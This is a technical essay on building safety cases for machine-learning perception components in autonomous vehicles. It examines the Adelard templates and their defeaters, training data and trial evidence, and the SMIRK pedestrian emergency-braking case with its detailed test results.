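The detector may therefore miss a person in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. Only dangerous errors need to count as misses, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, which could be fatal. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may do no harm. The requirement might become "on roads in daylight, at up to 20 km/h, the detector recognises an obstacle in time for the vehicle to stop in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters with a person".

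A team can test this requirement. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would support it with 95% confidence, provided that they were independent and representative of the vehicle's use. The requirement is also very demanding. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it plausible, for the technology of the time, to claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. That isn't quite the same measure, but a system that missed one person in five would miss 2,000 times as many people as the limit allows.

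Each figure in the calculation is also open to defeaters. People may stop getting out of the way once they trust the vehicle to stop for them, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the team should consider such changes. Multiplying by b assumes that the obstacle sensor fails independently of the detector. If the two always failed together, perhaps because fog affected them equally, the obstacle sensor would provide no protection and the limit for the detector would be 1 in 10 million. The detector's limit therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle and on the people around it.

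### What the workshops found, and how a defeater enters the diagram

Bloomfield and colleagues list eighteen defeaters for the requirements argument. Some are ordinary problems of requirements engineering that machine learning makes worse, such as disputes over which supplier is responsible for what. The following have more to do with learning or autonomy:

| Defeater | What it threatens | Suggested responses |
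|---|---|---|
| Requirements are difficult to trace into the learned component | Well-defined | Test more, and test again after every change |
| It is unclear which requirements to give the learned component and which to give ordinary software | Well-defined | Add guards and assume conservative performance |
| A numerical requirement may be wrong | Well-defined, valid | Use conservative figures and have machine-learning experts help translate performance into risk |
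| No established standards apply | Complete | Use the good practice that exists, justify departures from it, and begin with limited use |
| Nobody can identify every hazardous event | Complete | Search for accident sequences in simulation |
| A person who reviews the machine's decisions may be swayed by them | Valid | Train operators well, add checks and make displays clear |
| Nobody can find a practicable way to control the learned component's risks | Valid | Add guards or operator controls, begin with limited use, or don't deploy |

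Bloomfield and colleagues use traceability as one example of how to add a defeater to the diagram. The defeater challenges the claim that the requirements are well-defined. Beneath that claim, the team adds a branch for sources of doubt, where a red oval represents the defeater and an arrow marked "defeats" links it to the claim. A side-claim states that qualified people reviewed the requirements and identified the sources of doubt. A reader who distrusts the reviewers can raise a defeater against that side-claim too, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn against adding more complexity than the doubt justifies.

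The team then tries to turn the oval into an ordinary claim that evidence supports. For traceability, the evidence might be extra test cases and simulations, each linked to a specific requirement. The team might also rewrite the requirement to say more clearly which cases the component can and can't detect. If this resolves the doubt, confidence in the claim returns to roughly its level before the doubt was raised. The template has a place for calculating confidence, but Bloomfield and colleagues call the method "very much a research topic" and expect most teams to rely on qualitative judgement.

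However, extra tests don't make the requirement traceable. The engineer still can't point to the part of the network that detects people, and the team has instead given a different reason to believe the network detects them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a response may reduce a defeater's impact without removing it, or may change the case so that it claims less. Whatever remained of the defeater would be a residual doubt, but their worked diagram stops before that stage.

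Every requirements defeater raised in the workshops had a place somewhere in the overall case, which gives Bloomfield and colleagues some assurance about the case's structure. That assurance may be weak, because a category as broad as "the requirements are complete" can accommodate almost any omission. A stricter test would be to take accident reports from actual autonomous vehicles and check whether a team using the templates would have raised the relevant doubt beforehand.

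### Doubts about the hazard analysis

The requirements are only as complete as the list of hazards behind them. The hazard template divides its argument into inputs and outputs. For the inputs, the team claims that its criteria for judging risk are adequate, its method is appropriate, and its analysts are suitably qualified and experienced. For the outputs, the team claims that the analysts have found all the relevant accident scenarios, credible causes and potential controls.

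Removing the driver affects several of these claims. Crew may have fewer physical accidents, since fewer people are near the machine during a mission. But a human operator is a common control, and without one the analysts have fewer ways to reduce the risk of the vehicle making a bad decision. It also becomes harder to say who is "involved", which matters because military risk criteria treat harm to users differently from harm to bystanders. A maintenance technician is clearly a user, but a soldier who walks past the vehicle every day without any training in how it behaves is harder to classify. Bloomfield and colleagues list this ambiguity as a defeater and suggest drawing clear boundaries, agreeing them with the duty holders and limiting people's contact with the vehicle.

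Other defeaters concern the analysis itself. Hazards may change when the vehicle moves to a new place, so the team should review the analysis before each new deployment and define strictly where the vehicle may go. The likelihood of failures in a learned component is hard to quantify, so the team should assume the worst case if necessary. If the analysts find no feasible way to control a hazard, the team may have to redesign the system or restrict its use. Each new control can introduce its own failures, which the team also needs to check.

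Many of the suggested responses rely on the same few resources. The responses to five of the ten hazard-analysis defeaters rely partly on qualified people, but another of the ten is that such people are hard to find. Simulation is suggested as a way to find causes the analysts missed, but unreliable simulation tools are also on the list. A safety case can deal with this by checking each resource separately, for example by comparing the simulator's results with track trials. Otherwise, a team could rely on a simulator to find missing causes and on expert review to justify trusting the simulator, even though it lacks the experts to do that review.

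Limited deployment is another frequent suggestion. It provides experience that no simulator can, but the team has to justify the first months of use before it has that experience. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that this may mean accepting more risk for a period in return for greater confidence later, and they think justifying this would probably require some quantitative modelling. The early restrictions on the transport vehicle would therefore need to protect bystanders even if the detector performed much worse in use than in tests.

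### After the vehicle enters service

The second half of the time split is the claim that the vehicle will continue to meet its requirements. Its template develops the claims about change from the TIGARS outline. The team is meant to revise the safety case after each change to the design.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the team to weigh the risk of updating the vehicle against the risk of leaving a known flaw in place. They suggest introducing an update in stages, since the full effect of a change to a learned component may be hard to predict. During a staged update, two vehicles from the same fleet that meet at a junction may be running different versions of the software, so the team has to show that the versions are safe together as well as separately.

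After retraining a component, the team should run regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. But a better average can hide new errors, as the TIGARS retraining experiment showed. For example, a retrained detector might find more people overall but now miss people carrying stretchers. The team therefore needs to compare the versions hazard by hazard, which is a good reason for having grouped the test images that way. In their example diagram for changes, Bloomfield and colleagues leave the defeater about re-verifying the learned component in place, because the evidence may not be enough to rebut it.

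The vehicle's surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the vehicle. New kinds of equipment may appear at the base, or other autonomous vehicles may start using the same roads. In the invented calculation above, suppose a canteen opens beside the route and encounters rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year. The detector's limit then tightens from 1 miss in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 50,000. A test report that supported the safety case before the canteen opened may no longer be sufficient, even though the detector works as before.

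Bloomfield and colleagues recommend regular reviews of hazard logs and incident reports to check whether assumptions about frequency still hold. These would probably reveal the canteen, but they are less suited to gradual distribution shift. A detector doesn't record the people it misses, and if they all get out of the way, there may be no incident to report. In the sensor template, the suggested response to shifting data is to keep collecting data and regularly reassess the data sets and results. This will reveal missed people only if somebody labels a sample of ordinary journeys or compares the camera's output with another sensor's.

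A guard can also go out of date if it was set up for a particular version of the detector or a particular environment and either one changes. One of the guards that Bloomfield and colleagues consider uses a confidence score that the network learns to produce along with its answer. The team runs tests to choose the score below which the guard reacts, and has to choose it again after any change to the network. Bloomfield and colleagues note that repeating this work may be impractical for some applications.

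The template for the guard architecture lists an outdated guard among its doubts, but treats it as out of scope and refers the reader to the change template. The change template deals with it only through general procedures for reviewing and approving changes. Two of its eleven defeaters are the gradual degradation of sensors and adaptation too frequent for the procedures to keep up with, and the suggested responses to both include a guard. A team that followed both templates could therefore rely on a guard to catch drift without any specific argument that the guard itself had not drifted. A complete case would need a claim that somebody retests the guard whenever the detector or the environment changes, and a rule for deciding when the environment has changed enough to require a retest.

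The other change defeaters mostly concern deliberate changes. It may be hard to trace a change to the requirements it affects, to choose test cases for the modified component, or to specify a complex change adequately. Certifiers may not know how to judge the updated vehicle. The usual responses are more testing, analysis of the change's impact, and limited use at first. For a component that adapts very often, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest setting acceptable ranges for its parameters. This could work for a component with a few meaningful settings, but it would be difficult for a neural network because no one knows which ranges of its weights would preserve its ability to detect people.

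### Later use of the templates

Bloomfield and colleagues did not apply the templates to a specific vehicle. They said they would do this next, to further validate and refine the templates. Their evidence in 2021 was that a wide audience had received the templates well, which is an encouraging sign that the templates are clear but little evidence that a team could complete a case with them. Adelard does not appear to have published a completed case for the transport vehicle or the drone since then.

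The closest later work is *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Two of its authors work at Dstl, including Alec Banks, who had been sent Adelard's report. The paper's framework appears to build on the templates but is more quantitative. Dong and colleagues use a hazard and operability study to find out how a vehicle can fail. They then derive requirements for its learned component from a safety target for the vehicle, using fault-tree analysis, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that combine to cause it.

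For a component that classifies images, the resulting requirement is a maximum probability of misclassifying a random input. The calculation uses the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, so a mistake in a common situation counts for more than one in a rare situation. Changes like the new canteen would alter this profile, and Dong and colleagues propose continually monitoring the key quantities in their model during use. They suggest deciding what overall risk is acceptable by comparing the vehicle with human performance or with a system that has no machine learning.

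They tried the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical unmanned ground vehicle, in case studies meant to demonstrate and validate it. They call their way of deriving the requirements the most practical for now and think nobody should expect a definitive one while the technology is changing so fast.

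## A learned camera sensor: claims about training data and trials

The Adelard templates include an argument that a learned sensor meets the requirements from a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a camera with a neural network trained on labelled images to classify objects. The top claim is "Sensor has property P", where P might be detecting a certain share of pedestrians or giving an answer within a tenth of a second.

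### Separating the camera from the network

The argument first splits the claim in two. One part covers what any camera has to do, such as run on the vehicle's power supply, withstand heat and damp, and fail predictably when a component breaks. Engineers can support this part with conventional bench tests. The other part covers the network's task of recognising objects.

The split lets the team concentrate on the unfamiliar problem, but some faults don't fit clearly into either part. For example, condensation behind the lens blurs every image but leaves the electronics working, and the network may have been trained only on sharp images. The side-claim that the two parts cover everything therefore has to account for cameras that are degraded but not broken.

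The claim about the network is supported by two arguments, one based on how the team developed it and the other on how it behaved in trials. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the development process gives the team an initial belief about the sensor, which the trials confirm or revise. A side-claim, which they call "extremely important and technically challenging", has to justify combining the two arguments. They point to conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method, as one way to calculate the combined confidence.

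The team has to know whether the two legs share a weakness before it calculates anything. If the team fills gaps in its training images with images from a driving simulator, then runs its trials in the same simulator, the network might do well because it has learned how that simulator renders people. The trials would seem to confirm the development evidence independently when they don't, which would be an undercutting defeater for the side-claim.

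### What the team claims about its data

The development leg has four claims: the algorithm is suitable, the software platform and tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate, and the training process was good. Published papers and earlier use can support the first claim. Bloomfield and colleagues refer to their TIGARS work on code analysis for the second. They focus mostly on the claims about data and training.

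Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the team starts with a general collection of images, such as COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public set of labelled everyday photographs. The team then curates the collection, selecting and preparing images for the application. Results on COCO can show that a network is well made and fast enough, but the researchers think these results are unlikely to support a claim about accuracy in a particular application, because the photographs are unlikely to represent it.

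The team has to show that it has enough training data, that the data are diverse and validated, and that they contain the relevant features. Quantity and diversity are easy to confuse. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, who trained YOLO to find traffic lights in San Diego. Adding images very similar to the test images clearly helped, while adding images from Paris helped less, if at all. The number of training images is therefore poor evidence that the team has enough of the right kind. The experiment also shows that a team can raise a test score by making its training data resemble the test data.

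Diversity can also conflict with representativeness. Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers may need to include unusual events more often than they occur in use, since otherwise the network would hardly see them. This makes the overall test score hard to interpret. Suppose that half the people in a test set are in ordinary scenes, where the detector finds 99%, and half are in rare scenes, where it finds 80%. The overall score is 89.5%. If only 1 person in 100 on the actual route is in a rare scene, the expected rate there is

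0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 80% = 98.8%.

Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the route, and calculating it requires knowing how often the rare scenes occur. It also doesn't show the 80%, which may matter more if the rare scenes are the dangerous ones. A careful team would make a separate claim for each kind of scene.

The claim about training is that the team defined an adequate process, that competent staff followed it, and that it produced the right results. A common failure is overtraining, where the network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. The usual check is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set that the developers don't use until the end. If a team shuffles the frames of a video before dividing them, nearly identical images end up in all three sets, and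 an overtrained network can pass the test. Dividing the data by journey avoids this problem.

### From a simulator to the open road

The trials leg can draw on four kinds of trial, which Bloomfield and colleagues compare:

| Trial | Main advantages | Doubts it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated surroundings, with the network running on ordinary computers | Cheap, repeatable and possible early; the team can stage accidents safely | Images and sensor behaviour may be unrealistic; the network may behave differently in the vehicle |
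| Simulated surroundings, with the network running on the vehicle's own hardware | Also tests the hardware; still repeatable | The input is still partly artificial, and the vehicle doesn't really move |
| Test track | Real input, including surprises, with little risk to outsiders | The team has less control, and results are hard to repeat or trace to a cause |
| Open road | Real input in real traffic | The team has no control over events, outsiders may be at risk, and faults are hard to trace |

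The team generally has less control as trials become more realistic. In a simulator, it can make a child run out from behind a lorry a thousand times, changing the light or the child's speed each time. On the road, the team may never see this happen, and if the detector misses a child there, they may be unable to recreate the scene to find out why.

Open-road trials also provide images only from the routes, seasons and hours that the team drove. They may therefore leave the same gaps as the training data, especially if the same people planned both. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of trial, with more evidence for riskier systems. Each kind could make up for some of the others' weaknesses, provided the team checks the trials against each other.

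Unrealistic simulation could still be used to test whether the network detects that something is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulators with blocky objects, moving trees and pedestrians who walk impossibly fast. Training on such input is riskier, because the network might learn to treat it as normal.

### How the template answers each doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues summarise eighteen defeaters for the sensor, with possible answers. They also list some doubts about data in the text that don't appear in the summary. Grouped by source, the main ones are:

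| Source of doubt | Proposed answer | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Justify how the team collected the data, compare their features with test results, add images | Adds evidence |
| Unchecked data | Further checks, guidance for labellers | Adds evidence |
| Bias | None in the summary | Left open |
| Poisoning | None in the summary | Left open |
| Irrelevant features | None that addresses it directly | Left open |
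| Missing edge cases | Inject faults based on known incidents, sample rare cases, analyse the spread of test cases | Adds evidence, but not that the list is complete |
| Overtraining | Design tests to detect it | Adds evidence |
| Unrealistic trials | Use simulations of differing realism, study the difficult aspects separately | Adds evidence |
| Data distributions that move | Keep collecting data and reassessing results | Adds evidence about changes so far |

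None of these answers narrows the claim. This is surprising, because Bloomfield and colleagues include narrowing the claim among the possible responses for the guards that monitor a sensor. More evidence may show that the doubt was justified, as the night drives did in the earlier example. The team would then have to improve the detector or narrow the claim.

The three doubts without an answer are serious for a pedestrian detector. An average can hide bias. A detector that finds 9,800 of 10,000 people might find 8,955 of 9,000 adults but only 845 of 1,000 children. Separate results for each group would reveal the difference. The team could then collect more images of children and retrain the network, but it could hardly narrow the claim to adults unless it also kept the vehicle away from places where children go.

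Poisoning means tampering with the training data. An attacker might, for example, label people with a certain pattern on their jackets as background. The detector would still do well in ordinary tests, because nobody in the test images wears the pattern, and more tests of the same kind would add almost no evidence against poisoning. The team would need evidence about who could alter the images and labels, and whether anybody had. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reviewing the security of data sets in their requirements template, so a team could include that evidence in the sensor argument.

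Irrelevant features are things that happen to accompany the object in the training images. If most pedestrians were on zebra crossings, the network might rely partly on the stripes. The nearest entry in the summary concerns data that lack the relevant features, but a network can rely on irrelevant features even when the data contain the relevant ones. A team could test for this with images of people on grass or gravel and images of crossings without people.

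Mentioning a doubt in the text of a case but leaving it out of the list of defeaters is also a problem, because a reviewer working from the list could miss it.

### When the proposed answer is further research

Two entries concern the calculation that combines the evidence. The first is that no validated models exist for inferring how reliable a sensor's function is. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using more sophisticated models and doing further research. The second is that performance metrics for machine learning are hard to compare and combine, for which they suggest only further research.

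The metrics measure different things. Recall is the share of actual objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Developers can usually raise one and lower the other by changing the minimum confidence score at which the detector reports an object. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, with 100% as a perfect score. A team might have average precision from a public data set, recall from its own images, the share of people tracked in a video, and the number of times per million miles that a safety driver took over. No standard formula converts these into the probability that the car will miss a pedestrian.

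A case with this gap is incomplete until the team either resolves the doubt or openly accepts it as a residual doubt.

Accepting this doubt would be difficult to justify, because the team would have to estimate the resulting risk, and the doubt is about whether its test results can support any such estimate. The team would need another way to bound the risk, perhaps by assuming that the detector performs very badly and showing that the rest of the vehicle would still keep people safe.

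Counting open defeaters would be misleading here. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, an older measure that reports how many of a case's defeaters the team has resolved. A team that had resolved every doubt in the sensor summary except the one about metrics would score 17 out of 18. But that doubt could undermine the side-claim that connects development and trials, so it affects the conclusion drawn from all the other evidence.

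The team could also avoid the problem by not combining the metrics. It could define a miss as failing to recognise a person in time to stop, and count misses per encounter in conditions like those of actual use. The developers could still use the other metrics to improve the network, but the safety claim wouldn't depend on them. This would require more testing, because the team could no longer use its development evidence to reduce the number of encounters, which was about 30,000 in the transport vehicle's example.

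A related entry is that metrics may fail to measure safety. Bloomfield and colleagues propose justifying the link between each metric and safety, and connecting the metrics to the hazard analysis. This answer is more useful because it adds an argument that the team can write.

### 95% of the traffic lights in Vitória

Bloomfield and colleagues give three example claims, including the one about pedestrian tracking mentioned earlier:

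- a detection system correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitória, with 60% confidence;
- a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second;
- adding a guard that uses GPS reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80%.

They describe the example claims in their longer tables, which include these three, as "rather speculative". The traffic-light claim still shows how much a narrowed claim depends on the details of a trial. It is based on *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), in which Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues used YOLO to find traffic lights in camera images from a self-driving Ford at the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Vitória, Brazil. A map recorded which lights applied to the car's lane, and the system ignored any detection too far from where the map placed a relevant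 light.

The detector's training images came from Germany and San Diego. Its average precision was 85.6% on test images from Germany, 50.6% on those from San Diego and 55.2% on those from Vitória. Distribution shift may explain part of the gap between Germany and Vitória, but not all of it, since the detector did worst in San Diego, where some of its training images came from. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the training images included some from Vitória, which doesn't match the original account. A reviewer would need to know which account is right, because the Vitória result shows how the detector performs in an unfamiliar city only if none of the training images came from there.

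The system did much better with the map. Possatti and colleagues compared its answers with the correct ones in every frame of five recorded drives. Their counts add up to about 7,060 frames in which a red or green light was within 100 metres, and the system was right in about 6,710 of them, or 95%. The figure in the claim may come from this result, but they don't report a confidence of 60%.

The camera recorded 16 frames a second, so the 7,060 frames cover only about seven minutes of driving. They show the same few lights repeatedly, so they aren't thousands of separate tests. If each light counted as one independent and typical test, 18 correct answers in a row would support the 95% claim with 60% confidence, and 59 in a row would support it with 95% confidence. A claim with 60% confidence can describe the evidence accurately even though the true rate could well be lower than claimed.

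All five drives were also on one avenue. Bloomfield and colleagues narrow the claim to Vitória and add claims that the car drives itself only within the city and that its maps are up to date. But the city is much larger than the avenue, and Possatti and colleagues excluded rain and night driving from their work. The trial would better support a claim about that avenue in conditions like those of the recorded drives.

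All errors also count equally in the 95% figure. In most of the errors at red lights, the system failed to recognise a light that it expected from the map, and the car would then slow down and stop. It mistook red for green in about 13 of roughly 4,100 frames with a red light. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a separate claim for how often the system mistakes red for green, which would be more useful to a hazard analysis than the overall figure.

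The claim about pedestrians has a similar weakness. It appears to rest on a tracker that lost 19% of the people in a benchmark set of videos. A person counted as lost only if the tracker followed them for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. Bloomfield and colleagues also noticed that the rate at which the trackers they compared lost people was not much lower than the rate at which they missed people in individual images. This suggests that a detector that misses a person in one image often misses them in the next ones too, so using several images may help less than expected.

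The claim about the GPS guard doesn't include the number of false detections that remain after the 80% reduction, which could be two or two hundred a day.

### Perception evidence in 2025 and 2026

These examples describe detectors from the late 2010s, so a team writing a safety case now would have to test its own detector. Some recent research is useful because it examines doubts that the templates could only list.

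One such doubt is whether a detector that behaves the same way in simulation and on the road does so for the same reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They had ten image generators produce synthetic versions of 96 real driving photographs, then gave the real and synthetic images to three networks, which predicted a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For every image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change showed which parts of the image the network relied on.

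In 426 of the comparison's 2,880 results, about 15%, the synthetic image looked relatively convincing and gave a relatively similar output, but the network relied on noticeably different parts of it. On another 60 pairs of images, the correlation between similarity of outputs and similarity of reasons was close to zero for all three networks. For instance, a steering network could give the right angle in both versions of a scene while relying on the lane markings in one and an oddity in the sky in the other.

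In a safety case, this is an undercutting defeater for the inference from simulator results to performance on the road. Matching outputs would not be enough to resolve it, because a network that relies on an artefact of the simulator may fail when the artefact is absent.

The study is small, though. All the scenes came from one family of data sets, and none of the networks detected pedestrians. "Relatively similar" is also a low standard, since with the basic generator, the drivable areas that the network marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average. The method for finding the important pixels is noisy, and Safaei and colleagues present it as a diagnostic aid, not a safety certificate. They also tried training the generators to preserve what the networks relied on, but found no significant improvement. A team could therefore use the method to look for the problem,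 but would not yet have a dependable way to fix it.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that listing edge cases and dealing with them one by one can't scale and ignores how well the training data cover the possibilities. They instead judge whether each image is unusual compared with the network's training data. They also added fog to images of objects lying in the road to study combined difficulties. A team that lists fog and lost cargo separately could test both and still miss what happens when they occur together.

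This gives a team a better way to search for gaps than a list of past incidents, but the team still has to fill the gaps it finds. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which proposes a framework for assuring data sets throughout their life, notes that capturing events unlike those in the existing data requires dedicated data collection. The team can supplement real images with synthetic ones, but it then has to show that the network uses the same evidence in both.

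## A pedestrian emergency-braking system: a completed case built by another method

TIGARS and the Adelard templates only outlined their cases, but a Swedish project completed one for SMIRK, a much simpler system. This open-source demonstrator brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the full safety case for its learned component, the images and the test reports, so anyone can check the claims against the results. RISE, a Swedish research institute where several of them worked, hosts the code and warns against using it in a real vehicle.

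The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York, rather than Assurance 2.0. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) presented AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* as a set of safety-case patterns with a process for producing the evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that earlier proposals, including the Adelard templates, gave no guidance on linking the structure of a case to the work of developing the component.

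### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS has six stages, which follow the order in which developers build a learned component. Each stage ends with a piece of argument, and together these form the component's safety case. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented detector for stop signs:

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
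|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet | Detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into performance and robustness requirements that developers can test | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Remove German signs that don't occur on British roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
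| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks, logs the decisions and runs internal tests | Choose the network with the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen network, independently of its developers, on data they haven't used | Add fog until the network fails, and compare that level with the fog expected in use |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the network in the actual system and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after storing the weights less precisely to suit the car's computer |

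The team would derive the 95% in the first row from an analysis of the vehicle. They would decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and work out how many images the car needs before it can respond safely.

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, in which boxes beside the claims record context, assumptions and justifications. A justification partly fills the role of a side-claim in Assurance 2.0. The AMLAS patterns have no box for a defeater, so a doubt appears in the case only if somebody turns it into a requirement, an assumption or a log entry.

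### A minimal road and two hazards

Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain so that they could complete the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, with no other traffic, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

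A radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the requirements on the network apply within 80 metres. If the network finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images. A few simple rules then reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every step.

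The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard when no pedestrian is there, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The input check is meant to prevent ghost braking. When it rejects an object, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver.

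### Eight people and five shapes

The team made all the images in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industrial driving simulator whose catalogue supplied eight human models. They scripted 616 scenes for each model, 4,928 in all, in which the person crossed the road or walked along it at various speeds, angles and distances. In another 100 scenes, a plain geometric shape crossed the road. The camera car stood still throughout and recorded 10 images a second.

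They divided the images by human model and shape:

- **Development data:** a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder.
- **Internal test data (139,526 images):** a casually dressed woman, a man in business-casual clothes, a sphere and a cone.
- **Verification data (208,884 images):** a businesswoman, a boy, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

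This split is stricter than dividing by journey, because no test image shows a person or shape from the development data. Engineers who had not helped develop the network carried out the verification. The mix of men, women and children roughly follows that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, with a larger share of women to reduce the risk of bias. But the catalogue had no girls and no female road workers.

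The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLO with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch. It reports a pedestrian when its confidence reaches 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to limit false detections on the development data. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A badly fitting box around a distant child therefore counts as a false detection, even though the car should brake.

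The input check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs images like those it was trained on more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If x is the original, x′ the reconstruction and n the number of values in the image, SMIRK rejects the object when

(1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the shapes had too little effect on the total error. The final version receives only the contents of the detector's box, so it can recognise the shapes but no longer has access to most of the scene. It was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to treat that object as an anomaly in later images.

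### What the tests found

The main requirements and the results on the verification data were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as worded, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

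The first two rows count every image in range, including the few without a person. Of the images that showed a person within 80 metres, the detector and check together found the person in about 98%. On the internal test data, the four figures with the check were 95.9%, 0.31%, 0.012% and 0.24%.

The detector must also locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm, and its largest error on the verification data was 12.8 cm. It must process at least 10 images a second in the simulator, where the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

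Without the check, the detector produced too many false detections. The check rejected every basic shape, which solved that problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, it raised the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. The results for different groups of images show where the extra misses came from:

| Group | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with input check |
|---|---|---|---|
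| All | 208,884 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome group. Most of the children the component missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. Within 50 metres, it missed children in only 0.81% of images.

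The results for men are more worrying. The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Each human model appeared in the same scenes, so he should account for about a third of the 87,012 images that show somebody within 50 metres. The check and detector together therefore missed him in roughly 9% of his images at that range, which is above the 7% limit. His work clothes are a likely reason, since nobody in the training images wore anything similar.

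The team also tested the complete braking system in 38 driving scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK began braking for every pedestrian at the first opportunity, including in the four scenarios with the construction worker, and it never braked for a shape. The system still passed when the team randomly varied the settings by up to 10%.

Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in collisions. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 m/s before the impact. SMIRK passed both tests because its top safety requirement covers when it starts braking but not whether it avoids the collision.

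### An exercise: are three of the claims indefeasible?

The following exercise applies the Assurance 2.0 standard to three of SMIRK's central claims, to see whether credible new information could overturn them. It is not part of the published case.

One claim is that the component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The measured miss rate across all the verification images is 3.2%, so the claim holds for the set as a whole. It doesn't hold for every kind of pedestrian, as the construction worker shows. The same example counts against a separate requirement to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", which would have to be narrowed to pedestrians wearing clothing similar to that in the training images.

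SMIRK runs only in the simulator, so Borg and colleagues don't need to show that it would work on a real road. A company that wanted to reuse the case for a real car would need a substitution step from simulated images to real ones. The undercutting defeater for that step is that no real image contributed to the result.

The size of the verification set does little to resolve this doubt, because the set shows only three people. Even if these three were a random sample of the people who use country roads, and SMIRK had worked well for all of them, we could claim with 95% confidence only that it works for at least 37% of such people, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. But the three came from a simulator's catalogue, and SMIRK fell short of the limit for one of them.

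The margin is also small, because even with the check, the overall miss rate could only about double before it exceeded 7%. Yet one unfamiliar human model raised the misses for men from 54 to 2,600 with the same simulator, weather and camera. Real photographs differ from simulated ones in many more ways, and the check might reject most of the people in them. The claim would therefore have to be limited to simulated pedestrians until somebody tested the component on real ones. A first test could use only 42 independent and representative images, each showing a different person. If the component found all 42 people, the result would support the 7% limit with 95% confidence.

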